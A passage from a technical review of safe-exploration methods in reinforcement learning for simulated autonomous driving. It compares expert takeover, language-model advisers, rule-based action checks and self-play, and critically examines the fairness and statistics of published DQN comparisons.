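A human or rule-based driver can instead watch the agent and take control when a crash looks likely. This resembles an action check, but the driver may keep control for several seconds, and the agent can learn from the whole recovery. *D'BEAST* (2026) combines several approaches in CARLA. A rule-based teacher provides demonstrations and can intervene when the car should yield, while the learner explores by epsilon-greedy in its own episodes.

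Yan and colleagues report how many training episodes passed without a collision. In their takeover baseline, the intelligent driver model overrode unsafe behaviour. In half of the tasks, neighbouring cars sometimes forced their way into the ego vehicle's lane.

| Task | Collision-free training episodes, plain DQN | With takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road | 0% | 91.4% |
| Merging | 0% | 94.2% |
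| Exiting | 0% | 81.9% |
| Two-lane road, forced lane changes | 0% | 46.9% |
| Merging, forced lane changes | 4.7% | 0% |
| Exiting, forced lane changes | 0% | 91.8% |

In ordinary traffic, takeover prevented most training collisions, but only 48.2% of the resulting agent's merging tests were collision-free. The poor results with forced lane changes may be because the intelligent driver model reacts to the car ahead and doesn't predict when another car will cut in, though that wouldn't explain why exiting became safer. The zeros for plain DQN are also puzzling, since 97.3% of its merging tests were collision-free.

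Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained a soft actor-critic agent with continuous actions in MetaDrive, in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*. The agent recorded 29.07 safety violations during training, fewer than the other methods they compared, including earlier ones with human takeover. The low count isn't due to human takeovers alone, because the system also automatically blended the agent's action with a safer one when risk was high.

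The expert driver has to take over at the right moment. Suppose the ego vehicle is closing on a car at 10 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². If the other car keeps its speed, the ego vehicle needs 8.3 metres to avoid it. A driver who waits until the time to collision is half a second has only 5 metres. One who takes over at four seconds easily prevents the crash, but the agent never experiences a gap below 40 metres at that closing speed. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which concerns imitation of an expert rather than reinforcement learning, describes this trade-off. In its CARLA tests, following the expert's plan shortly before a takeover did not always prevent the collision, partly because of timing and partly because the expert had information outside the learner's field of view.

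Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, vary when the expert takes over according to the agent's experience. A set of learned models predicts the probability of a safety violation and the uncertainty of that prediction. The expert takes control when a weighted sum of the two exceeds a threshold. This threshold falls when the models have recently predicted the traffic badly. If the threshold were 0.6 in familiar traffic and 0.2 in unfamiliar traffic, for example, a sum of 0.4 would trigger a takeover only in unfamiliar traffic. The agent then imitates the expert's recovery. However, the method starts from a policy that can already drive, so it doesn't address the first crashes of an agent learning from scratch.

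Continuous human oversight also places heavy demands on operators and makes large-scale use difficult, according to *From Learning to Mastery* (2025). Watching all 160,000 training episodes of *SARAD*, at about 22 seconds each, would take a person nearly 1,000 hours.

### How SARAD uses a language model

*SARAD* trains a DQN in highway-env on a four-lane road with nine other cars. When the exploration rule calls for an exploratory action, a language model, Qwen-Plus, acts as the adviser.

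1. **Describe.** A program turns the positions and speeds of the cars into text.
2. **Retrieve.** The system searches a database for the past situations most similar to the present one and adds them to the text. It saves ordinary driving with a probability of 20%. After a crash, it asks the language model to explain the mistake and choose again, then saves the new answer.
3. **Advise.** The language model picks one of the five usual actions.
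4. **Check.** A much smaller language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, estimates whether the action will lead to a collision. If the risk is too high, a fixed rule takes over, for example by braking.

A separate network, the *discriminator*, learns to tell the language model's choices from the DQN's. For each action it outputs *D*, the estimated probability that the language model would have made that choice. The DQN receives a bonus of −0.2 ln(1 − *D*), so an action with *D* = 0.5 earns 0.14 and one with *D* = 0.9 earns 0.46. The DQN can still go against the advice if the ordinary reward for doing so is high enough.

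This bonus is never negative, so it also rewards the agent for staying in the episode. With highway-env's rescaled reward and the study's discount factor of 0.9, a constant bonus of 0.14 would lower the break-even crash risk from 3.7% to 3.1% per second, so the agent could become more cautious even if the advice were worthless.

### How many crashes did SARAD prevent?

The table gives the results for the last 80,000 steps. All the variants with an adviser also have a collision predictor, which is a conventional statistical model except in the last row.

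| Method | Average episode | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 23.25 s | 22.60 |
| Adviser and conventional predictor | 24.38 s | 23.86 |
| The same, with discriminator | 24.41 s | 23.81 |
| The same, with discriminator and retrieval | 24.39 s | 23.84 |
| The same, with the small language model as predictor | 24.88 s | 24.19 |

The best variant improved both measures by about 7%. The simplest variant achieved most of that gain, and the discriminator and retrieval added almost nothing. The learning curves show one representative run per method, so differences of half a second could easily be due to chance.

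*SARAD* bases its claim of safer exploration on longer episodes and gives no collision rate. Since an episode ends only in a crash or after 40 seconds, the average episode lengths imply that at least 42% of the plain DQN's episodes and 38% of the best variant's ended in a crash. If the crash risk was constant throughout an episode, the rates were about 70% and 65%.

Those crash rates correspond to about 3.0% and 2.6% per second. With ε = 0.05, the study's final value, random actions cause a crash in 0.4% of decisions at the invented rates. Removing random actions could therefore account for the whole difference, even if the network learned nothing from the advice. Test drives with exploration switched off would have settled this, but the study reports none.

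Training the collision predictor also required crashes. Its training data included 20,000 examples from the three frames before a collision, collected beforehand in simulation. If each crash supplied at most three examples, collecting them took at least 6,667 crashes. A fair count of training collisions would include these crashes, unless the same predictor was reused for many later agents.

### When frequent takeovers make the agent worse

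In *Large Language Model guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision Making*, Pang, Wang and Li (2024) use GPT-4o as an adviser and ask it for an action at every training step. The car takes that action only when a rule based on time to collision flags the agent's own choice as hazardous. In their main version, these takeovers happen only in randomly selected episodes. The learner has the usual five actions but isn't a DQN. Throughout training, a further term keeps its policy close to the adviser's.

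In highway-env, the car starts in the leftmost of four lanes, among 30 other cars, and has 20 seconds to reach a point 500 metres ahead in the rightmost lane. The researchers trained the agents for 500 episodes, then tested them in 50 drives without the adviser.

| Help during training | Reached the target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 26% |
| Demonstrations in the buffer | 52% | 24% |
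| Takeover in some episodes | 90% | 10% |
| Takeover in any episode | 44% | 56% |

The agent trained with takeovers in any episode earned more reward in training than the agent trained with takeovers only in some episodes, about 10 points per episode compared with 6. Without the adviser, however, it collided more than five times as often. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the agent exploring too little on its own. Similarly, when Krasowski and colleagues removed their agents' mask, the agents crashed in about a quarter of test drives.

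Their comparison suggests a conflict between safety in training and safety afterwards. The more successful agent experienced the results of its own hazardous actions in the episodes without takeovers, and some of those actions presumably caused crashes. Pang and colleagues don't report training collisions, so the size of this trade-off is unknown. A method like *SARAD* should have less of this problem because the network still carries out its own greedy actions and learns from their results, but it also prevents fewer crashes in training for the same reason.

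### Mistakes and delay

Language models can also be poor drivers. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, Qwen3-14B completed only 31% of merging drives without a collision, compared with 62% for a plain DQN after 20,000 decisions. Gemma3-12B completed 75%, but mostly by driving slowly. In one example, the time to collision was one second in the car's own lane and the left lane, and four seconds in the right lane. Both models slowed down, though the researchers judged that a person would move right.

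The same study also used the two models to score a DQN's actions during training. When the scores made up half the reward, a DQN trained for 50,000 decisions completed 99% of highway drives with Gemma's scores and 57% with Qwen's, compared with 89% for the plain DQN. The DQN trained with Gemma's scores averaged about 22.6 m/s, and the one trained with Qwen's averaged about 27.8 m/s. The models received only the car's speed and its time to collision with the car ahead, so their scores couldn't account for whether a lane change cut off a car behind. Newer or larger models may do better, but a developer would need to test a model's driving before relying on it to make exploration safer.

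An agent can outperform an imperfect teacher if the guidance is phased out. In *TeLL-Drive*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as a teacher for only the first 10% of training, then gradually relaxed a limit on how far the student's policy could differ from the teacher's. The student had a higher success rate than its teacher in all three highway-env tasks. It also outperformed a plain DQN, with a success rate of 88% against 58% at an intersection, but it used a different algorithm and a more elaborate network. The study doesn't report how many collisions occurred during training.

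Delay matters less in simulation than on the road, because a simulator can be paused until the answer arrives. Pang and colleagues measured 3.72 seconds per decision for their language model and 0.01 seconds for the trained agent. With highway-env's example schedule, an adviser would make about 1,950 of the 20,000 decisions. At 3.72 seconds each, that adds about two hours to a training run that otherwise takes 25 minutes. A real car at 25 m/s would cover 93 metres before it got an answer, so a language model that slow couldn't take over in an emergency.

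## Are the published comparisons with DQN fair?

Most of the safety methods described so far outperformed an unprotected baseline in the studies that introduced them. How convincing those results are depends on what the researchers measured, how well they set up the baseline, and how many drives and training runs they used.

### What a comparison should report

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead by itself |
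|---|---|---|
| Training collisions | How much harm the learning process would do on a real road | An agent that barely moves has few |
| Test collisions | How safe the finished agent is | They leave out the crashes during learning |
| Speed or distance | Whether the car makes progress | A fast agent may be reckless |
| Task success | Whether the car merged, turned or arrived | A drive may count as a success even if the car crashed afterwards |
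| Learning speed | How much experience the agent needs | An agent that settles early for a low score looks quick |
| Spread across training runs | Whether the result is likely to happen again | A method can be consistently bad |

Training collisions are most useful when reported as a total. Suppose two agents each train for 500,000 decisions and crash in every episode, one after 100 decisions and the other after 300. Both have a collision-free rate of zero, but the first crashes 5,000 times and the second about 1,670 times.

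A crash rate means little without a measure of progress. The CARLA agent that averaged 0.45 km/h is the extreme case, but a car can also drive normally and avoid the hard part of its task. In Yan and colleagues' June 2026 CARLA study, an agent trained with expert takeover had to take a motorway exit. It avoided a collision in 97.8% of its test drives but took the exit in only 0.1%, so it crashed about 22 times for every exit it completed.

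Learning speed should be measured against the same target return for every agent, but Yan and colleagues measure it as the number of training steps until an agent's return reaches 90% of its own peak. An agent that peaks at 50 points therefore has to reach only 45, while one that peaks at 230 has to reach 207. Their plain DQN learned at a moderate to high speed on this measure, although almost every training episode ended in a crash.

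### The CARLA study of June 2026

The study by Yan and colleagues is a good test case because it covers training, testing and task success, and has more baselines than most. It compares their method with seven: a group of ten people in a virtual-reality driving simulator, a plain DQN, a Lagrangian DQN, expert takeover, a DQN with a reward based on safe distances, and two versions of an action check. The simpler version is a ranking check like that of Mirchevska and colleagues, and the other adds rules for more complicated roads.

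Training lasted 500,000 steps of 0.125 seconds each, or about 17 hours of simulated driving. Each episode lasted at most 40 seconds. The road was called a motorway, but the ego vehicle could go no faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the other cars started at 5 to 6 m/s.

The researchers' own method combines up to 11 DQNs with a safe-distance rule. The first network chooses between speeding up, holding speed, slowing down and changing lane. If its choice breaks the rule, the system uses a network that lacks that action. If that network's choice also breaks the rule, the system uses one that lacks both rejected actions. If no action passes, the car holds its speed. Random exploratory actions go through the same test. The reward also depends on the rule, because the car earns points for speed only while it keeps a safe distance.

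The table shows the share of episodes without a collision on the two-lane road. In the last two columns, cars in the next lane could cut in front of the ego vehicle when it came close to them.

| Method | Training | Test | Training, forced lane changes | Test, forced lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 0% | 8.6% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Lagrangian DQN | 89.5% | 96.9% | 79.2% | 37.9% |
| Expert takeover | 91.4% | 89.1% | 46.9% | 78.1% |
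| Safe-distance check | 100% | 100% | 75.5% | 38.0% |
| The same, with extra rules | 99.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 87.5% |
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.9% |

In ordinary traffic, the simple check left no room for improvement. The Lagrangian DQN came close in tests, but it crashed more than 160 times in training, since 89.5% of its episodes were crash-free and 500,000 steps make at least 1,562 episodes.

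The simple check failed on forced lane changes, probably because it assigned each car to a single lane. The extra rules treat a car near the lane line as if it were in both lanes, so the ego vehicle can react before the other car has finished moving over. With those rules, the check's test result rose from 38.0% to 87.5%. The full method added only 5.4 points, so most of its advantage over the simple check seems to come from the extra rules rather than the additional networks.

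When Yan and colleagues removed one component at a time, the full method's test result fell to 38.8% without the multiple networks. This appears to contradict the previous point, but the mechanism that selects a network also rejects unsafe actions, so removing the networks presumably removed that check too. Testing a single DQN with the same rules, reward and check would have shown what the other ten networks contribute.

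The human drivers' results could have shown how hard the traffic was, but Yan and colleagues give them only as points on a plot. They add only that the drivers' speed was moderate to high and that their safety varied with traffic density.

### Figures that don't fit together

The results for merging and exiting are harder to interpret. These are from tests in ordinary traffic.

| Method | Merging: no collision | Merging: success | Exiting: no collision | Exiting: success |
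|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 97.3% | 59.3% | 62.1% | 0% |
| Lagrangian DQN | 57.1% | 57.1% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Expert takeover | 48.2% | 89.3% | 97.8% | 0.1% |
| Safe-distance check | 100% | 87.0% | 99.7% | 42.3% |
| The same, with extra rules | 100% | 86.2% | 99.4% | 50.2% |
| Full method | 100% | 89.8% | 100% | 80.2% |

At merging, the plain DQN avoided collisions almost as often as the versions with checks, but its success rate implies that it neither crashed nor merged in at least 38% of drives. It also never completed a training episode there without a collision, even though it avoided one in 97.3% of tests. Its return was likewise much lower at the end of training (−139) than in the tests (182).

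Random exploration could explain the gap only if there was a great deal of it. The published collision-free share is 0.000 after rounding, so fewer than one episode in 2,000 can have been collision-free. With 320 decisions per episode and ε at 0.05, nearly half of all random actions would have to cause a crash, although each lasts an eighth of a second. With ε at 0.5, about one in 20 would be enough. The list of training settings gives no value for ε. Alternatively, the researchers may have tested a network from before the end of training.

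Yan and colleagues also define the training measure in two ways, first as the fraction of training episodes without a collision and later as the number of training collisions. They must mean the first, because the plain DQN's 0.000 would be a perfect score under the second, yet they describe its training safety as near zero and their own method's training as collision-free.

Other figures are suspect even under the first definition. With forced lane changes at merging, the takeover agent reportedly crashed in every training episode, yet its final training return was 73 points. A collision loses 320 points, so the agent would have had to earn nearly 400 points before each crash. By comparison, the best method's final return was 95. The plain DQN's final training return at exiting was −80.89 both with and without forced lane changes, an unlikely coincidence for two different tasks.

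The takeover agent's success rate at merging (89.3%) is higher than its collision-free rate (48.2%). This is possible if a drive counts as a success once the car joins the main road, even if it crashes later. A reader who saw only the success rates would think this agent was as good as the full method.

A check prevented nearly all training collisions in ordinary traffic, and a plain DQN didn't. That broad result doesn't depend on any of these figures, but the study is poor evidence for how often a plain DQN crashes while learning to merge.

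### Did the plain DQN get a fair chance?

A baseline can lose because its developers spent less effort on it. On the two-lane road, the plain DQN crashed in 91.4% of test drives, while the worst rate among the measurements from other studies was 84%. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, a plain DQN crashed in 11% of highway drives after a tenth as many decisions. The tasks differ, but such a poor result with slow traffic and only two lanes suggests that the settings were poor for the DQN.

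The short time step may be part of the reason. A car closing at 5 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 0.8 seconds to match the speed of the car ahead, so braking has to start one decision before the crash at one decision per second, but about seven decisions before it at eight per second. One-step targets pass the low value of a crash back only one decision at a time, while an action check doesn't depend on this process.

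Yan and colleagues list a single set of training settings and describe no separate search for each method. Using the same settings for every method favours whichever one the researchers had in mind when they chose them, a problem similar to the one Knox and colleagues warned about in reward tuning. Of the two Double DQN baselines from 2019, one always crashed and the other seldom did, which shows how much the set-up matters. Giving each method an equal tuning budget would be fairer.

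Better tuning can't remove the gap in collisions at the start of training, however, because even a well-tuned plain DQN has to crash before it can learn what causes crashes. Weak tuning is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the gap in test collisions than the gap in early training collisions.

The choice of score can also favour one side. On the two-lane road, Yan and colleagues scored each test drive by adding up

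$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{v}{v^*} + \frac{1}{4}R_1 + \frac{1}{4}R_2$$

over all steps and subtracting 320 for a collision. Here *v* is the car's speed and *v\** the desired speed. *R*₁ and *R*₂ are 1 when the car keeps a safe distance from the cars ahead in its own lane and the next lane, and 0 otherwise. Up to half of the score therefore rewards obedience to the rule that the checks enforce. The plain DQN's own reward combined speed with collision penalties, so it had no direct reason to keep those distances. The collision rates don't have this bias, which makes them the better basis for comparison.

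In this study, the network received the same exact positions and speeds from the simulator as the rule did, which answers the objection that the rule had an unfair advantage in its inputs. However, the rule's designer already knew how braking distance depends on speed, while the network had to learn this from crashes. An action check is meant to supply such knowledge, so using it is fair. The exact values do limit what the comparison shows, because a rule that works with perfect positions may work less well with a camera's estimates. Repeating the comparison with noisy positions would show how much of the check's advantage remains.

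A rule-based driver that doesn't learn would be a useful extra baseline. If it drove as safely and as fast as the DQN with a check, learning would have added little, as in the emergency-braking tests by Shi and colleagues.

The last objection is that researchers often build the traffic in which they test their own method. Yan and colleagues designed both the forced lane changes and the rules that handle cars near the lane line, so their test exposed a weakness their method was well equipped to handle. The comparison can still be fair within one simulated world, since every method faces the same cars, but it doesn't show that the ranking would be the same with other hazards, such as a car ahead that brakes suddenly. They varied the traffic density, training every method with 24 surrounding cars and testing it with 8 to 44, but the forced lane changes were their only deliberate hazard. On three-lane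 roads, where they give no results for the baselines, the full method crashed in 13.4% of drives with forced lane changes.

### How little 100 drives can show

Yan and colleagues used 100 episodes for each test condition on the two-lane road, and ten runs of 100 for each of the other tasks. A figure such as 8.6% can't come from 100 episodes, so some of the two-lane results must also combine several runs. The difference matters because 100 drives without a crash are weak evidence of safety. If the true crash rate per drive is *p*, the chance of *n* drives without a crash is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a perfect result one time in 20 is given by

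$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is about 3% for 100 drives and 0.3% for 1,000. The check's perfect training record on the two-lane road is stronger evidence than 100 perfect tests, because it covers at least 1,562 episodes and so rules out rates above about 0.2% in that traffic.

The limits look worse when expressed as distance. One hundred drives of 40 seconds at no more than 10 m/s cover at most 40 kilometres, so even if none of them ends in a crash, the true rate could still be one crash every 13 kilometres. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites rates for human drivers of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States and as many as one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. Showing by the same method that a car crashed less often than the San Francisco figure would take about 186,000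 such drives without a crash.

Comparing two methods also takes many drives. If one crashes in 5% of drives and the other in 10%, researchers need about 430 drives per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 5.4-point gap between the full method and the check with extra rules could easily be due to chance if each figure came from 100 drives, but not if each came from 1,000.

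More test drives can't make up for too few training runs. Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights and random actions may end up driving very differently. If the standard error of 5.9 points in Toadere's experiment reflects the differences between the five DQNs, their individual collision rates had a standard deviation of about 13 points. A researcher who trained one DQN and one safer agent could easily see a 13-point gap even if the methods didn't really differ. Single training runs remain common, as with the learning curves in *SARAD*.

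Published margins of error don't always account for differences between training runs. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) gives a margin with each collision rate, such as 46.6 ± 1.1%. About 2,000 test drives of a single network would produce margins of that size by chance alone, so the paper's margins probably leave out these differences.

Researchers can also make a method look safer by choosing which of its saved networks to report, as in the SafeDQN study. This is a problem when they use the same drives to choose the network and to measure its crash rate. Xie and Liu avoided this by using a separate validation score to choose the network. Choosing the best network is otherwise reasonable, because a developer would do the same before putting one in a car.

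### Comparisons with a separate cost

Outside driving, researchers who study safe exploration usually leave crashes out of the reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 tasks in which an agent receives a reward for its goal and a separate cost for unsafe events. The simulator rearranges the surroundings for every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

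Ray and colleagues object to a fixed penalty because a designer can't calculate in advance which penalty will produce the required level of safety, and because even a penalty that eventually produces a safe agent doesn't limit the harm done during training. They recommend measuring the final agent's reward, whether its cost is within the limit, and its *cost rate*, the average cost per step over the whole of training.

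The cost rate includes everything the agent did, so harm done during learning counts even if the final policy is good. It doesn't show when the harm happened, though. An agent that crashes 500 times in its first 50,000 steps and never again has the same cost rate over 500,000 steps as one that crashes every 1,000 steps throughout, although the measure of final cost distinguishes them.

Safety Gym's baselines include unconstrained PPO and TRPO, to show that the tasks aren't safe by default. A plain DQN usually serves this purpose in driving studies, but it can't in Safety Gym because the tasks need continuous actions.

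MetaDrive's separate cost serves the same purpose for driving. The simulator's reward also includes a crash penalty, but by default it is only 5 points, while each metre of progress earns 1. An agent that crashes near the end of a long route can therefore still score well on reward, but the separate cost shows the crash.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) is a recent example with traffic. Its method, COX-Q, learns from a replay buffer like a DQN but has continuous actions. It explores by shifting each action in the direction that might earn more reward. If the expected cost is below the limit, the shift is as large as the limit allows. If the cost is already too high, COX-Q uses only directions predicted to lower the cost without lowering the reward. It also discards the lowest cost estimates, because training tends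 to make cost estimates too low, just as it makes a DQN's Q-values too high.

Li and colleagues trained COX-Q and four other methods for 512,000 steps in each of three SMARTS scenarios and tested each trained policy on 2,000 drives. Each cell in the table gives the total number of collisions and road departures during training, followed by the number of collisions in testing.

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
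|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 3,697; 331 | 4,969; 183 | 5,513; 195 |
| Soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier | 1,570; 194 | 1,755; 33 | 1,965; 55 |
| CAL, which uses cautious cost estimates | 1,544; 186 | 739; 23 | 1,675; 36 |
| ORAC, which explores without a limit on cost | 3,215; 97 | 3,589; 18 | 3,837; 28 |
| COX-Q | 1,665; 99 | 1,123; 12 | 1,794; 21 |

The ranking depends on the measure. CAL had the fewest unsafe events in training in all three scenarios, while COX-Q had the fewest test collisions in two of them. Over the three scenarios, COX-Q had 16% more unsafe events in training than CAL and 46% fewer test collisions. ORAC had the fewest test collisions when overtaking, but it ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 drives, compared with none for COX-Q.

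These figures have some of the same weaknesses as the DQN comparisons. Li and colleagues trained each method only once on the driving tasks because training took so long, although they used ten runs for their simpler robot tasks. The training counts also leave out the first 5,120 steps, which are only 1% of the total but are probably when the untrained agent crashes most often. Li and colleagues acknowledge that COX-Q can't control its exploration properly early in training because its cost estimates aren't yet reliable.

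Even so, the study shows how many unsafe events each method had before reaching its final level of safety, which most driving comparisons with DQN don't show. Its baselines don't include a DQN, so it can't show how COX-Q would compare with one.

Some methods have a mathematical safety guarantee, and they exist for both continuous actions and the discrete actions that a DQN needs. In experiments with an inverted pendulum, only these methods kept the system safe throughout. A pendulum is much easier to keep safe than a car in traffic, because traffic includes other drivers, who can violate the assumptions behind the proof.

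### How the strongest simulated drivers learn

The strongest simulated drivers of 2025 and 2026 don't use DQN. They mostly learn by *self-play*, in which one network controls all the cars in a scene and learns from all their experience. The best-known example is Gigaflow (2025). According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), it trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated road. Each agent in the CARLA study by Yan and colleagues covered at most 625 kilometres. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that Gigaflow drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, counting collisions and departures from the road.

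*Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that Gigaflow and a similar simulator, GPUDrive, both train with PPO. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, learns from it and collects a new one. DQN's main advantage over such methods is that it can use each record many times. That advantage shrinks when a simulator generates new experience quickly by running hundreds or thousands of scenes at once. Old records are also less useful in self-play, because they show how the other cars drove under an earlier version of the network.

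The same approach now works from images. *Pictura* (2026) trains a driver with PPO from each car's own view of the road, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains one directly from pixels. Both use simple, fast graphics instead of photorealistic ones.

Gigaflow's distance between incidents was measured in traffic made up of its own copies, so it isn't directly comparable with human crash rates. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested PPO drivers after up to 100 billion steps of self-play. They almost never caused a collision among copies of themselves but did worse among cars that followed the intelligent driver model, and more training didn't close this gap. Gigaflow reduces this gap by varying the reward during training, so that some cars drive more aggressively than others. *SPACeR* (2025) describes how drivers trained by self-play can also behave in ways that people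 don't expect and can't safely coordinate with.

Training on more varied roads also helps. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, agents trained on ten maps collided in 46.6% of tests among cars following the intelligent driver model, compared with 7.6% for agents trained on 50,000 maps. Most DQN studies train on a single stretch of road, which may be one reason their agents do badly when the traffic changes.

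Reproducing the best results is difficult. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* followed Gigaflow's broad approach with an open-source simulator, but its drivers didn't reach Gigaflow's performance. A small laboratory can train a plain DQN in highway-env on a laptop in under half an hour, which helps explain why it remains a common reference point. Comparing a DQN with and without a safety mechanism can show what the mechanism contributes, but not that the resulting driver is among the best in simulation or that the mechanism would help a driver trained on a billion kilometres.

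These systems don't solve safe exploration either. According to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, its agents also started with random behaviour and crashed frequently. Some researchers now deliberately make simulated training more dangerous. In *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Ou and colleagues (2026) train a second network to put the current driver in as much danger as possible by changing the speeds and starting times of the cars that matter most to it. The driver then practises on those scenes. After about 4 million simulated kilometres, the driver's no-collision score was 99.8% in the first stage of a standard benchmark and 96.7% in the harder second stage. This approach is reasonable if all the crashes happen in a simulator, but it would be unacceptable for a car that had to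 learn on the road.
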